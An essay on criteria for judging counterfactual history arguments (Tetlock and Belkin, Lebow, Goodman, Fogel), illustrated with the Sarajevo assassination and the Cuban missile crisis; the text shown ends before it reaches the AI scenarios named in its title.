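# Standards for plausible counterfactual history, and whether they apply to scenarios about the future of AI

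## What is counterfactual history, and why does it need rules?

Counterfactual history is the study of what would have followed if a past event had gone differently. Historians have practised it since Herodotus, who held that the Persians would have conquered Greece if they had won the battle of Salamis in 480 BCE. Systematic rules for doing it well date only from the 1990s.

The most common example in writing on counterfactual history is the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in the Bosnian capital, Sarajevo, on 28 June 1914. As he and his wife Sophie drove to the city hall, one of a group of nationalist conspirators threw a bomb at their car and missed. Gavrilo Princip, another of the group, believed that the plot had failed. Later in the visit, the cars at the head of the procession took a wrong turn and had to back up, and the archduke's car stopped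 beside Princip. He fired two shots at point-blank range and killed the couple. Austria-Hungary, with German encouragement, used the murder as a pretext for war with Serbia, and by early August most of the great powers of Europe were fighting.

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow thinks the killing almost didn't happen. In *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?* (2000), he points out that it would not have happened if the procession had stopped after the bomb or kept to its planned route. Levy goes further in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), arguing that, beforehand, the attempt was more likely to fail than to succeed.

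One counterfactual claim is that if Franz Ferdinand had survived, there would have been no European war in 1914. The supposed change, the archduke's survival, is the claim's *antecedent*. The supposed outcome, no war, is its *consequent*. The claim also needs a *connecting principle*, a generalization or mechanism that links the two. Here it might be that the government in Vienna would not have attacked Serbia without a provocation as grave as the murder of the heir. With a different principle, the same antecedent leads to a different consequent. Lebow (2009) writes in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* that until quite recently most historians thought of Europe in 1914 as dry kindling. On that view, some other provocation would have started the war, and the archduke's survival would at most have delayed it.

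The antecedent itself is ambiguous. Princip might have fired and missed, or missed the archduke and killed Sophie. He might never have fired after the bomb went off, or there might have been no plot at all. Levy lists these variants because each would have left Vienna with a different grievance. "No war" is just as ambiguous. It can mean no Austro-Serbian war or no general war, either in the summer of 1914 or for years afterwards.

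### Why causal claims bring counterfactuals with them

Historians can record what happened without using counterfactuals, but they can't explain why it happened without them. To say that the assassination caused the war, for example, is to assume that, other things being equal, the war would not have occurred without the assassination.

Levy notes one exception. Saying that x was *sufficient* for y means that y had to follow once x was there. It doesn't imply anything about what would have happened without x, since something else might have been sufficient too. A believer in the dry kindling can therefore say that the murder was enough to start the war without making a counterfactual claim. But believers usually add that another spark would have come along, which is a counterfactual.

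The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that a researcher who thinks C caused E, but cannot run an experiment, has only two ways to check. One is to find other actual cases that resemble the first in the respects that matter but lack C, and see whether E occurred in them. The other is to imagine the original case without C and argue about what would have happened.

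This choice arises from a study's degrees of freedom, which are the number of cases minus the number of explanatory variables minus one. When the result is negative, the cases cannot support a causal conclusion. One case and one suspected cause give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Fearon lists 22 causes that scholars have proposed for the First World War, including nationalism, tight alliances, the Russian mobilization and the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, and he doesn't claim the list is complete. One war and 22 causes give −22. The only remedy is to add cases, and when too few real ones exist, researchers have to imagine the rest.

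His main illustration is a thesis of the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, who blamed the First World War partly on a "cult of the offensive", European leaders' belief that striking first brought enormous advantages. One could test this by collecting many international disputes, measuring what the leaders in each believed about first strikes, and checking whether the believers went to war more often. Van Evera instead imagined the leaders of 1914 correctly judging the strength of the defence. He assumed that they would have acted rationally on that judgement, and concluded that they would have mobilized more slowly and that the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. This conclusion depends on the assumption of rationality and on what Van Evera knew about 1914, not on a count of cases, so a critic has to attack either the assumption or the knowledge.

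To show that cause A mattered more than cause B, a researcher needs at least two imaginary cases, one with A but not B and one with B but not A. Studies with large samples also rely on counterfactuals. A regression on observational data supports a causal interpretation only if the causes it omits do not vary systematically with the ones it includes. Fearon shows that this assumption is equivalent to the counterfactual that if the cases had taken other values on the measured causes, the unmeasured causes would not have been systematically different.

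Fearon claims only that people who explain single events depend on counterfactual argument, whether or not they admit it, and that they would do better to admit it. Their dependence on it doesn't make it reliable, and Fearon declines to say whether it is.

### The historians' objections

Many historians have rejected counterfactual history. A. J. P. Taylor, the historian of European diplomacy, said that a historian should never speculate about what did not happen. The economic historian M. M. Postan thought the might-have-beens were "not a profitable subject of discussion". Lebow counts E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, among the critics. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott had nearly the opposite complaint, that counterfactuals were too scientific. Levy quotes him describing them as "a monstrous incursion of science into the world of history".

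E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, gave his reasons at more length in *What Is History?* (1961). He granted that one can always play "a parlour game with the might-have-beens of history". But he said that a lecture on whether the Wars of the Roses were inevitable would sound like a joke, while lectures on whether the Russian Revolution was inevitable draw a serious audience. He thought this was because many people had suffered from the Bolshevik victory or still feared its consequences, and enjoyed imagining something more agreeable.

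That point concerns motives, and a question can be good whatever the motives of the person asking it. Carr makes a more fundamental point about accidents. In his example, Jones has drunk too much and is driving a car with defective brakes when he kills Robinson at a blind corner. Robinson was crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Carr accepts that Robinson would have lived if he had not run out of cigarettes, but rejects this as the cause of death because a craving for cigarettes, unlike drink, bad brakes and blind corners, does not explain other accidents. He argues that historians should likewise keep to causes that they could apply to other situations.

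Fearon concedes much of this, agreeing that a factor can pass the test of "without A, no B" and still not deserve to be called a cause. But the Robinson story is an argument only against idle counterfactuals. Investigators who dismiss Robinson's wish for cigarettes as a cause of the accident must still ask whether the car would have stopped in time with working brakes.

Lebow replies that the sceptics often use counterfactuals themselves, in narratives they present as purely factual. He cites Carr, who insisted in his history of the Soviet Union that Stalin had hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without Stalin. Carr might have disowned that reading, but his own book on method contains a plainer example. A few pages after the parlour-game remark, Carr names Lenin's death among the accidents that "modified the course of history".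 That claim requires some notion of the course history would have taken had Lenin lived.

Such hidden claims can do harm. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, former Kennedy officials and many scholars claimed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had been firmer in earlier confrontations. According to Lebow, they had no evidence for this, yet it became conventional wisdom and helped shape later policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and sent the missiles secretly because he feared that the American navy would stop an open shipment.

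Lebow concludes from cases like this that factual and counterfactual arguments differ in degree, not in kind, since both connect causes to outcomes by inference from incomplete evidence. That seems right for explanations, but the difference in degree can still be large. A newly opened archive can show directly that Khrushchev sent the missiles in secret, but what he would have done against a firmer Kennedy can only be inferred from evidence about his motives. Some sceptics see a limited use for counterfactuals. Richard J. Evans, a Cambridge historian and a fierce critic of the genre, accepts that they let historians test the strength of their causal explanations, according to Prospect's review *Altered Pasts by Richard J Evans*.

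The sociologist Max Weber made the essential argument half a century before Carr wrote. His essay on "objective possibility", which most later writers date to 1905, appears in English in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. It is part of a critique of the historian Eduard Meyer, who had defended the importance of chance and individual decisions against colleagues who wanted history to discover laws. But Meyer thought it pointless to ask what would have happened if Bismarck had not decided on war with Austria in 1866. Weber replied, in a passage that Fearon quotes, that answering the question settles how much causal significance that decision had among countless other factors. Meyer could hardly claim that Bismarck's choice mattered while refusing to ask what would have followed from a different one.

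By "objective", Weber meant that a possibility must follow from the known circumstances and general knowledge of how people and institutions behave, so a writer's ability to imagine it is not enough. He borrowed the idea from Johannes von Kries, a physiologist and theorist of probability who had worked on how the law should attribute a deed to a person. Later writers took their preference for small changes to the record from the same essay. The rest of the essay had less influence. Fearon, who ranks it among the best things written on the subject, was surprised at how seldom social scientists had applied it.

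### Plausible worlds and miracle worlds

Counterfactuals have different uses, and an antecedent that is useless for one may suit another. A *plausible-world counterfactual* has an antecedent that could realistically have come about. Franz Ferdinand's survival is an example, since it requires no new technology or change in anybody's beliefs, only that his procession keep to its route. Such counterfactuals are suited to explaining particular episodes, such as whether the assassination was a cause of the war. Lebow adds a second condition, that the antecedent must have a real chance of leading to the consequent. Many events that nearly happened would probably have changed nothing important.

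A *miracle-world counterfactual* supposes, for the sake of analysis, an antecedent that could not realistically have come about. The political scientist John Mueller imagined the decades after 1945 without nuclear weapons. He argued that the superpowers would have stayed at peace regardless, because they were satisfied with the status quo, remembered the Second World War and feared another conventional war on that scale. Lebow classes this as a miracle, because removing the bomb would require changing a century of scientific and political history. The legitimate use of such a counterfactual is to test a theory. If Mueller is right about what would have kept the peace, the long absence of war between the superpowers is not good evidence that nuclear deterrence works. Comparison with real cases could not settle the matter, since there were no nuclear-armed great powers before 1945.

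So an argument about 1914 would face a serious objection if the archduke could have escaped only by a miracle, but the fact that somebody was bound to invent the bomb doesn't weaken Mueller's argument.

### Counterfactuals of convenience

Historians can accept the same plausible antecedent and still disagree about what would have followed. Lebow and Levy both suppose that Archduke Franz Ferdinand was not assassinated in 1914. Levy reports Lebow's view that Russian power would have kept growing and by 1917 would have forced the German army to replace the Schlieffen Plan, its design for a rapid offensive against France, with a more defensive strategy, making war much less likely. Levy answers that German leaders would have foreseen this and had strong reason to fight before it happened. Both men know the history, but they can't check their predictions against it because there are no records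 from a 1917 without the war.

Scholars who stress accident and scholars who stress deep social forces regularly come to opposite conclusions about the same events in this way. Carr's suspicion about motives is partly justified, because a writer with a thesis to defend can choose the antecedent, the connecting principle and the point at which to stop the story. For example, when the Soviet Union or China did not attack Berlin or Taiwan, American scholars of deterrence in the Cold War counted a success for deterrence, assuming that an attack would have come without American threats. When Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba, they said that stronger threats would have prevented it. Lebow calls this confirmation tautological. Whatever Moscow did, these scholars could choose a counterfactual that made it support the theory.

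The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin worried that rival schools of thought would all do this, using what they called "counterfactuals of convenience". In 1996 they proposed six criteria to make that harder.

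## What standards have been proposed?

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) brought together political scientists and psychologists who relied on counterfactuals but had no agreed standards for judging them. The editors' opening chapter sets out the six criteria. Levy credits them with the first systematic attempt to turn the ordinary tests of a good explanation into rules for counterfactuals, and most later lists are revisions of theirs.

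We can test all six on one argument about the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and several civilian advisers wanted to bomb the sites. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The counterfactual is that if Kennedy had followed his hawkish advisers, there would have been an air strike and then war.

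### The six criteria

*Clarity* means specifying the antecedent and the consequent, and changing one cause at a time. The Kennedy argument does neither. An air strike might be a raid on the missile sites alone, or a much wider attack to prepare for an invasion. War might mean fighting confined to Cuba, a Soviet move against West Berlin or a nuclear exchange. The criterion excludes arguments that can be defended only because they are vague, as when a writer predicts nuclear war and, when challenged, claims to have meant a skirmish in the Caribbean.

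How the change comes about also matters. Futures of Science's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), a philosopher's commentary on the six criteria, gives an everyday example in which there is no oatmeal in the kitchen. The philosopher would have eaten bread instead if the children had finished the oatmeal, but probably not if nobody had been shopping, because then there would have been no bread either. Likewise, Kennedy might have ordered the strike because Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who argued for restraint, was ill that week, or because a spy had reported that the missiles were about to be fired. In the second case, Khrushchev's intentions are different too. The commentary recommends stipulating a change that has no side effects, which is harder for a president's decision than for the breakfast example.

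Levy also wants writers to state whether the consequent is certain or only probable, and whether the antecedent could have led to other outcomes. But he recommends only a moderate amount of detail, because each added detail makes the imagined history less likely. In a moderately detailed version of the Kennedy argument, for example, Kennedy orders a raid on the missile sites in the first week of the crisis, and the bombs kill Soviet soldiers. Khrushchev hits back at an American target, Kennedy retaliates, and within days the two countries' forces are fighting openly.

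The second criterion, *logical consistency* or cotenability, requires the connecting principles to be compatible with one another and with the antecedent. Here the main connecting principle is that Khrushchev would not have left the deaths of Soviet soldiers unanswered. A writer might explain Kennedy's change of mind by imagining reliable intelligence that Moscow would not fight. That makes the strike easier to believe, but if the intelligence had been right, there would have been no war. Putting the more hawkish Richard Nixon in the White House causes a similar problem, because he might already have overthrown Castro in 1961.

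Under *historical consistency*, or the minimal-rewrite rule, an antecedent should alter as few well-established facts as possible. This excludes, for example, a Napoleon armed with missiles. The air strike fits the rule well. Kennedy's advisers had proposed it and he had considered it, so the counterfactual changes one decision and leaves the weapons, the people and their beliefs as they were. Levy would also apply the historical record to the rest of the story. After changing Kennedy's decision, the writer would have to keep Khrushchev, the military balance and public opinion as they were in October 1962, unless there is a reason why the strike would have changed them.

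*Theoretical consistency* requires the connecting principles to agree with well-established theoretical generalizations. This excludes principles that a writer has made up for the occasion or that conflict with what researchers know about how governments behave. It is less clear whether any well-established generalization covers how Khrushchev would have reacted. During the Cold War, some American specialists thought Soviet policy was expansionist and others thought it was defensive. Those who thought it expansionist could argue that Moscow probed for weakness and would have retreated when it met force. Those who thought it defensive could argue that Khrushchev would have fought, because the strike would have looked like the start of the invasion he feared. Both groups could claim that their principles agreed with theory.

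*Statistical consistency* is the same requirement applied to statistical generalizations. It is meant for arguments in which a rare sequence of events seems likely because it makes a good story. Levy's example of good enough data comes from American football, where analysts have recorded so many games that they can state a team's chance of winning at any moment, and so can estimate how much a dropped pass reduced the team's chances. No comparable data exist for October 1962, because no nuclear power had ever openly bombed another's troops. A researcher could widen the comparison to all attacks by one great power on another's forces and would find that many led to war, but in nearly all those cases the attackers had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. The answer depends on which cases the researcher counts as similar, and statistics can't settle that choice.

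*Projectability*, the last criterion, requires the writer to work out what else would be true if the connecting principles were true, and to check whether it is. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked which observed regularities can be extended to unobserved cases. Some regularities are accidents. The Futures of Science commentary gives the example that its author owns only Adidas shirts, which is no reason to think that a shirt from a Nike shop would have become an Adidas one if he had put it in his wardrobe. In a passage Levy quotes, Tetlock and Belkin warn that counterfactuals without testable implications leave us "marooned in hypothetical worlds of our own subjective making".

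The principle about Khrushchev does have such implications. If Soviet leaders could not leave an attack on their troops unanswered, they should have reacted with force on other occasions. In March 1969, Chinese soldiers killed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soviet forces hit back hard some days later, yet the two governments stopped short of general war. This mildly supports the claim that Khrushchev would have retaliated and is mild evidence against the claim that retaliation would have led to war, though it is a single case with different leaders and a different enemy. The criterion is useful because it lets historians test claims about an imagined attack against real events. It also rules out the principle that Soviet leaders never backed down in a crisis, because Khrushchev backed down in October 1962.

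Futures of Science doubts that such tests can do all that Tetlock and Belkin hoped. A generalization yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, either the generalization or the assumptions may be wrong. Newton's theory gave the wrong orbit for Uranus because nobody knew about Neptune, and the theory survived. The reasoning is also circular, because an accidental generalization is one that would have failed if background conditions had been different, which is itself a counterfactual. Both points are fair, but the circularity is a bigger problem for a philosopher looking for a definition than for a historian, who can find out that a claim about Soviet leaders fails in 1969 without defining "accidental".

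By the six criteria, the Kennedy argument is stronger on the air strike than on the step from the strike to war. The strike is clearly stated, consistent and close to what happened. The step to war depends on a principle about Khrushchev that neither theory nor statistics can confirm, though other cases give it some weak support. A strict reader would reject the argument at that step, but would also have to reject the opposite conclusion, that Khrushchev would have accepted the loss, because it is no better supported.

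### Lebow's eight criteria

Lebow thought several of the existing standards were unrealistic or too restrictive. In 2000 he proposed eight standards for plausible-world counterfactuals. He took four from Tetlock and Belkin, altering some, and a fifth from later work by Tetlock.

| Tetlock and Belkin, 1996 | Lebow, 2000 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1. Clarity | Kept and extended: also state the conditions that the antecedent needs |
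| Logical consistency (cotenability) | 2. Logical consistency | Kept |
| – | 3. Enabling counterfactuals must not undercut the antecedent | Added |
| Historical consistency (minimal rewrite) | 4. Historical consistency | Weakened: the kind of change matters more than the number of changes |
| Theoretical consistency | 5. Theoretical consistency | Weakened: name the theories, findings or assumptions relied on |
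| Statistical consistency | – | Dropped as a separate test |
| Projectability | – | Dropped |
| – | 6. Avoid the conjunction fallacy | Added, from Tetlock |
| – | 7. Recognize that causes and outcomes are interconnected | Added |
| – | 8. Consider second-order counterfactuals | Added |

Lebow extends clarity to cover antecedents that look modest until someone asks what they require. Some historians have argued that prompt public health measures would have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. Lebow points out that European towns would have had to believe that human action could stop a disease from spreading. They would also have needed the power to restrict travel and trade against the wishes of merchants and the wealthy. Neither condition was realistic at the time, and large-scale quarantines against plague came only in the eighteenth century. An *enabling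 counterfactual* is a further change needed to bring the antecedent about. Lebow's third criterion requires writers to list the important ones and consider their effects on the consequent.

The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging a detailed chain of events to be more probable than its steps allow. The probability of the chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. After Kennedy's strike, the path to war requires three more steps: Khrushchev retaliates, Kennedy responds and the fighting spreads. If each has an even chance, the probability of that path is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. With five such steps, it would be about 3 per cent.

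This arithmetic is easy to misuse, because one in eight is the chance of war by that particular path only. The chance of war by any path is higher, since war could also have come through, for instance, an American invasion of Cuba or an officer acting without orders. Lebow therefore asks writers to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a group of worlds with something in common, or merely any world other than the actual one. A writer who claims only that an air strike would have prevented the peaceful settlement of 28 October has much less to prove than one who predicts a nuclear exchange.

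Lebow's seventh and eighth criteria rest on his view that nobody can change one thing in history and leave the rest alone. He compares history to a spring mattress, in which cutting one spring shifts all the others. The writer has to say what else the antecedent would have changed and what might have happened after the consequent, since later events can return history to its old course. Tetlock and Belkin asked for one cause at a time, so in a sense Lebow took their problem more seriously than they did. He accepted that tracing every consequence would never end, and asked only for the developments most likely to undermine the argument.

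The lists differ most on theory. Tetlock and Belkin require agreement with well-established generalizations. Lebow requires only that writers name the theories and assumptions behind their argument so that readers can judge them, which means an argument that openly relies on a bad theory would meet his standard on this point but not Tetlock and Belkin's.

### Must a counterfactual rest on good theory?

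Tetlock and Belkin intended the requirement of established theory to restrain counterfactuals of convenience. When they surveyed the theories scholars had used to support counterfactuals, they found the result "disturbing", because each school of thought could produce its own favourites.

The sociologist Edgar Kiser and the political scientist Margaret Levi went further in their chapter of the 1996 volume, and wanted theory to generate the counterfactuals. They argued that a researcher without a theory faces a practically infinite number of possible counterfactuals and has no way to choose among them. They wanted a general theory that explains how individuals come to act as they do, states the conditions in which it holds, and lets researchers deduce what would follow. Even with such a theory, they preferred to keep counterfactuals for cases where direct evidence was scarce.

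The social theorist Jon Elster thought that a theory can support a counterfactual only if it is weak enough to admit the antecedent but strong enough to give a clear conclusion. A theory so complete that it showed Kennedy was bound to choose the blockade would rule out an air strike. One loose enough to allow any choice by Kennedy would probably also allow any reply by Khrushchev, so nobody could say whether there would have been a war. Elster's condition is a good one, but it's hard to think of a theory in world politics that meets it.

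The psychologist Robyn Dawes proposed the strictest standard. In a commentary in the same volume, he wrote that counterfactual inferences are justified "if and only if" they belong to a system of statistical relationships for which there is reasonable evidence. This rule would allow a football analyst to say what would have happened after a different pass, but it would exclude almost all counterfactual claims about the missile crisis.

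Lebow first replies that the necessary theories don't exist. He cites George Breslauer, a specialist in Soviet politics, who observed that fifty years of intensive research on behaviour had produced no established laws in history or most of the social sciences. Tetlock and Belkin also expected disagreement about which theories of world politics were well established. In a field with several rival theories, each camp regards its own as established, so the rule against counterfactuals of convenience is weakest where people most need it. Breslauer found that this had happened in American studies of the Soviet Union. The expansionist theory was so widely accepted that scholars and officials welcomed counterfactuals that agreed with it but would have failed Tetlock and Belkin's tests.

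Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller, two political scientists who studied American policy towards Iran, disputed the projectability criterion's assumption that new evidence could settle the matter. They argued that neither the expansionist nor the defensive theory was stated in a form that anyone could prove false, even with good evidence. They were equally sceptical of Dawes's statistics, because supposedly known regularities about another country's motives were too often ideological convictions. Lebow and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein had found the same fault in data sets on deterrence, whose compilers had relied on their political assumptions to decide what counted as a Western success. Any base rate drawn from such data would therefore reflect the compilers' own counterfactual judgements.

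Requiring minimal change also makes it hard to test theories. Most theories of international relations are about large things, such as whether states are democracies or how power is divided among them. Small, realistic changes seldom alter these variables, so testing the theories usually means rewriting a good deal of history. For example, to test whether democracy would have made Russia more peaceful after 1918, one has to imagine a democratic Russia, which Lebow thinks would probably mean changing its economy, its class structure, its ideology and perhaps the outcomes of its wars. Each of those changes could have affected foreign policy by itself.

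Lebow then argues that the most believable turning points are accidents, such as assassinations, illnesses, undelivered messages and last-minute changes of route. These are mostly unconnected with politics and lie outside any theory of it, but he does not see why that should count against them. Medical researchers, he says, choose their counterfactuals without deriving them from theory. An epidemiologist may assign arbitrary values to the virulence of HIV or the success rate of a treatment to find out which combination of measures would most limit the spread of HIV. In his view, researchers should judge a counterfactual by how it is used rather than where it came from.

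This is a strong objection to Kiser and Levi, but a weaker one to Tetlock and Belkin. Their criteria require theory to support the link between antecedent and consequent, and a historian can have a theory of what Vienna would have done if Princip's shots had missed without having one of why they hit. The HIV example supports their criteria. The epidemiologist can choose arbitrary starting values because, as Lebow himself says, the equations for how infections spread are robust. Historians have plenty of accidents to choose from, but they don't have equations like these.

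Accidents can even help researchers find regularities. Levy describes a study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared successful and failed attempts on leaders' lives. They treated the difference between the two as luck, so they didn't need to explain why some attempts succeeded. They found that successful assassinations, unlike failed attempts, affected the likelihood of war and institutional change. This is evidence that a leader's death can matter, though it doesn't show what would have happened in 1914 if Franz Ferdinand had lived.

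Levy, writing fifteen years after Lebow, takes a position between the two camps. He agrees with the theorists that only theory can connect an event that never happened to its consequences, since nobody can look up what followed. But he doesn't insist on laws. A generalization that holds only under particular conditions is enough if the case met those conditions, and a writer may use different theories for different steps as long as they don't contradict one another. He treats statistical consistency and projectability as parts of theoretical consistency since, in his view, a generalization that fails them was never well established. He rejects Dawes's "if and only if", saying that where there are no good statistics, evidence about leaders' beliefs, their likely advisers and their plans for various contingencies can support an argument. He does keep the core of projectability, the requirement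 that the theory behind a counterfactual have testable implications in the real world.

That standard seems the most useful for Kennedy's air strike. The historian can draw on Soviet contingency plans and the record of other crises without needing a general law of superpower behaviour, but cannot invent a rule that applies only to Khrushchev. This requires detailed knowledge of the period. Even the economic historian Robert Fogel, who wanted historians to deduce counterfactuals from explicit models, thought a "casual interloper" would use the models badly.

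The Futures of Science commentary takes a more relaxed approach and proposes mapping the histories that each school's theory allows, so that readers can see the whole range. It points out that critics have attacked even the much-studied thesis that democracies do not fight each other, over its samples, its definitions and its neglect of other causes. If scholars rejected every theory with such problems, no counterfactual reasoning would be left. A map would show that the schools agree on the air strike but disagree about Khrushchev's reply, which would help in deciding what to look for in the archives. Readers who want to know whether Kennedy was right to reject the strike would still have to decide which school to believe.

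### Different purposes, different standards

Lebow thinks much of this disagreement comes from people wanting to use counterfactuals for different purposes. Elster, Fearon and Dawes worry most about uncertain consequents because they want to use counterfactuals to test theories. They are right to worry about this for that purpose. If a theory implies that an air strike would have led to war, and nobody can establish whether it would have, the counterfactual can't be used to test the theory.

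Fearon's fallback for such cases is to show only that the actual outcome would not have happened without a given cause. This may be possible even when we can't show what would have happened instead. Lebow used this method against theories that attribute great changes in the international system to deep structural causes. He argued that each change required several independent chains of events to come together, and also a catalyst, which a small accident could have prevented. If so, structural theories can identify when a great change becomes possible but can't show that it was inevitable.

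A researcher looking for gaps in a theory can apply looser standards. Lebow's example is the question of whether Soviet communism would have developed differently if Lenin had lived longer or someone other than Stalin had succeeded him. Historians have not answered it, but trying to do so forced them to state their assumptions about Stalin, the party and the Soviet state, for which they could then look for evidence. The political scientist Steven Weber, another contributor to the 1996 volume, thought counterfactuals worked better as "mind-set changers" and "learning devices" than as data. He feared that strict rules would encourage researchers to vary only the causes they already understood, where they had least to learn.

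People also use counterfactuals to judge policies and outcomes, by comparing what happened with what they think would have happened otherwise. Their judgment can depend on which comparison they choose. The conventional view is that the Allied victory in the First World War was good because it kept Germany from dominating the continent. Lebow argues that it was a disaster for Polish Jews, because there would almost certainly have been no Hitler and no Holocaust if Germany had won.

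Lebow argues that, for most purposes other than testing, whether an argument is clear, complete and consistent matters more than whether anyone can confirm it from outside. This is persuasive for finding gaps in theories but much less so for judging policies. The claim that a firmer Kennedy would have kept Soviet missiles out of Cuba was clear and consistent, but by Lebow's own account it was wrong and did harm. Officials who draw lessons from counterfactuals need them to be at least roughly true.

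When researchers cannot check a counterfactual claim directly, they sometimes measure something else. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, studied which past American decisions about China had mattered. They interviewed 15 experts, read the work of many more, and sorted American opinion into four schools. They then estimated the probability each school would give to various future events, and how those probabilities would change if American policy had been different. By their estimate, the school most alarmed by China would give a 39 per cent chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years, or 32 per cent if Washington had pressed Taiwan more consistently to build up its defences.

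The researchers call this a silver standard, which they used because no gold standard exists. It measures what analysts believe rather than what would have happened, and the numbers are the researchers' interpretations of those beliefs. The result suggests that the policy that hawks most wanted would have made little difference to the hawks' own forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the policy would have made a difference to China.

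Lebow exempts miracle-world counterfactuals, such as Mueller's scenario of a Cold War without nuclear weapons, from most of his criteria. He judges them by whether they make researchers think about problems they would otherwise miss.

In his view, the criteria help researchers weed out poor arguments, mainly unclear, illogical or incomplete ones, but cannot show that the remaining plausible-world counterfactuals are true. Two historians could both start from Kennedy's air strike, state their assumptions, and consider the side effects and what would happen after the first outcome. One could conclude that there would have been a war and the other that Khrushchev would have backed down, and both could satisfy all eight criteria. Levy would also require writers to test their counterfactual explicitly against its competitors, so each historian would at least have to address the other's argument.

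Choosing between them requires good evidence of what Khrushchev wanted and feared. For a book on Cold War crises, Lebow and Stein searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials from both sides, but they found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Khrushchev's and Kennedy's main decisions. They suspect that Khrushchev himself was never clear about which of his aims in Cuba mattered most. He also told various officials whatever he thought they wanted to hear.

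## When does a counterfactual undermine its own starting point?

Logical consistency is harder to apply than it looks. It seems the easiest of the criteria because readers can check whether the parts of an argument fit together without going to an archive. But changing one fact can disturb others, so a writer also has to decide which facts of the actual world to keep. In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who coined the term "cotenability", looked for a rule for deciding this and couldn't find one that worked.

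### Goodman's match

Nobody struck a certain dry match, but it seems true that if somebody had, it would have lit. Striking alone doesn't guarantee a flame, so the inference also relies on background facts: the match was dry and well made, and the room had oxygen. Dohrn (2020), in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, follows Goodman's attempts to say which background facts we may use.

When we ask what would have happened if somebody had struck a match, we can't keep all the actual facts, because one of them is that nobody struck it. That fact contradicts the supposition, and anything follows from a contradiction. Leaving out that one fact isn't enough. If Jones was in neither of the Carolinas, we can ask where he would have been if he had been in one of them. Keeping the fact that he wasn't in South Carolina lets us prove that he would have been in North Carolina, but keeping the fact that he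 wasn't in North Carolina lets us prove that he would have been in South Carolina.

The match did not in fact light. If we keep that fact, along with the oxygen and the good workmanship, and suppose that somebody struck the match, it follows that the match was not dry. So the silly claim that a struck match would have been damp seems to have the same kind of support as the sensible claim that it would have lit.

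Goodman's answer was to admit only those facts that would still have held if the antecedent had been true. Write A > C for "if A had been true, C would have been true". His proposal then has two parts:

- A > C is true when C follows logically from A together with some set of true statements, each of them cotenable with A.
- A statement P is cotenable with A when A > not-P is false.

The second part uses the symbol that the first part was supposed to define, so the definition is circular. In the match example, we may assume the match was still dry only if it is false that it would have been damp had it been struck. The argument that it would have been damp relied on the fact that it did not light. To exclude that fact, we must show that the match would have lit if struck, which is what we set out to prove. Goodman conceded, "I do not at present see any way of meeting the difficulty."

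The same trick works on history. There was no war in October 1962. Suppose a historian keeps that fact, imagines that Kennedy had ordered an air strike, and also believes that the deaths of Soviet soldiers would have led to war. It follows that the strike would have killed no Soviet soldiers. Nobody argues like this, because the peace obviously depended partly on what Kennedy did. But that is already a counterfactual judgement, and historians who disagree about what the peace depended on will also disagree about which facts to keep.

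Later philosophers, including David Lewis, tried to escape the circle by comparing whole possible worlds. Historians can use a more modest test and check what a writer's own connecting principles imply about the antecedent. This test requires no general rule about background facts, and it can show that an argument fails by its own principles.

### Fogel's railroads

The best-known argument to face this charge is about American railroads. In the early 1850s, boats carried six times as much freight as railroads did, but by 1889 railroads carried five times as much as boats. Most economic historians concluded that the country could not have grown as it did without railroads. Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, replied that the shift proved only that railroads were cheaper. If trains and boats did much the same job, a tiny difference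 in price would have been enough to shift the freight to trains.

Fogel calculated the *social saving* of the railroads for 1890, which he defined as the extra cost of sending the same goods between the same places without them. If P₀ is the price of shipping without railroads, P₁ the price with them, and Q the quantity actually shipped, the saving is (P₀ − P₁) × Q.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the trains. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, reports that if horse-drawn wagons had been the only alternative, the saving would have been more than a third of national income. But much of the country had rivers and canals. According to a review by the economic historian Lance Davis, Fogel's 1964 estimate of the saving on long hauls of wheat, corn, beef and pork from Midwestern markets to the East and South was only 0.6 per cent of gross national product (GNP). That figure allows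 for the disadvantages of boats, such as lost cargoes and canals that froze in winter.

Short hauls between farms and local markets mattered more, because without railroads many farmers would have had to use wagons. Fogel first estimated that railroads saved 2.5 per cent of GNP on these hauls. The estimate fell to about half that when he allowed for better roads and 5,000 miles of new canals, which he had planned from maps of the terrain. After a rough extension to other freight, though not to passengers, he concluded that the railroads had added at most 4.7 per cent to GNP. Davis translates this into a delay of three months. Without railroads, Americans would have reached the income per head of 1 January 1890 by the end of that March.

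Fogel also argued that without railroads there would have been a strong incentive to invent the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a society able to invent and produce automobiles would almost certainly have developed railroads too. In a passage quoted in Futures of Science, Tetlock and Belkin ask why a theory of innovation that requires cars fifty years early doesn't also require railroads.

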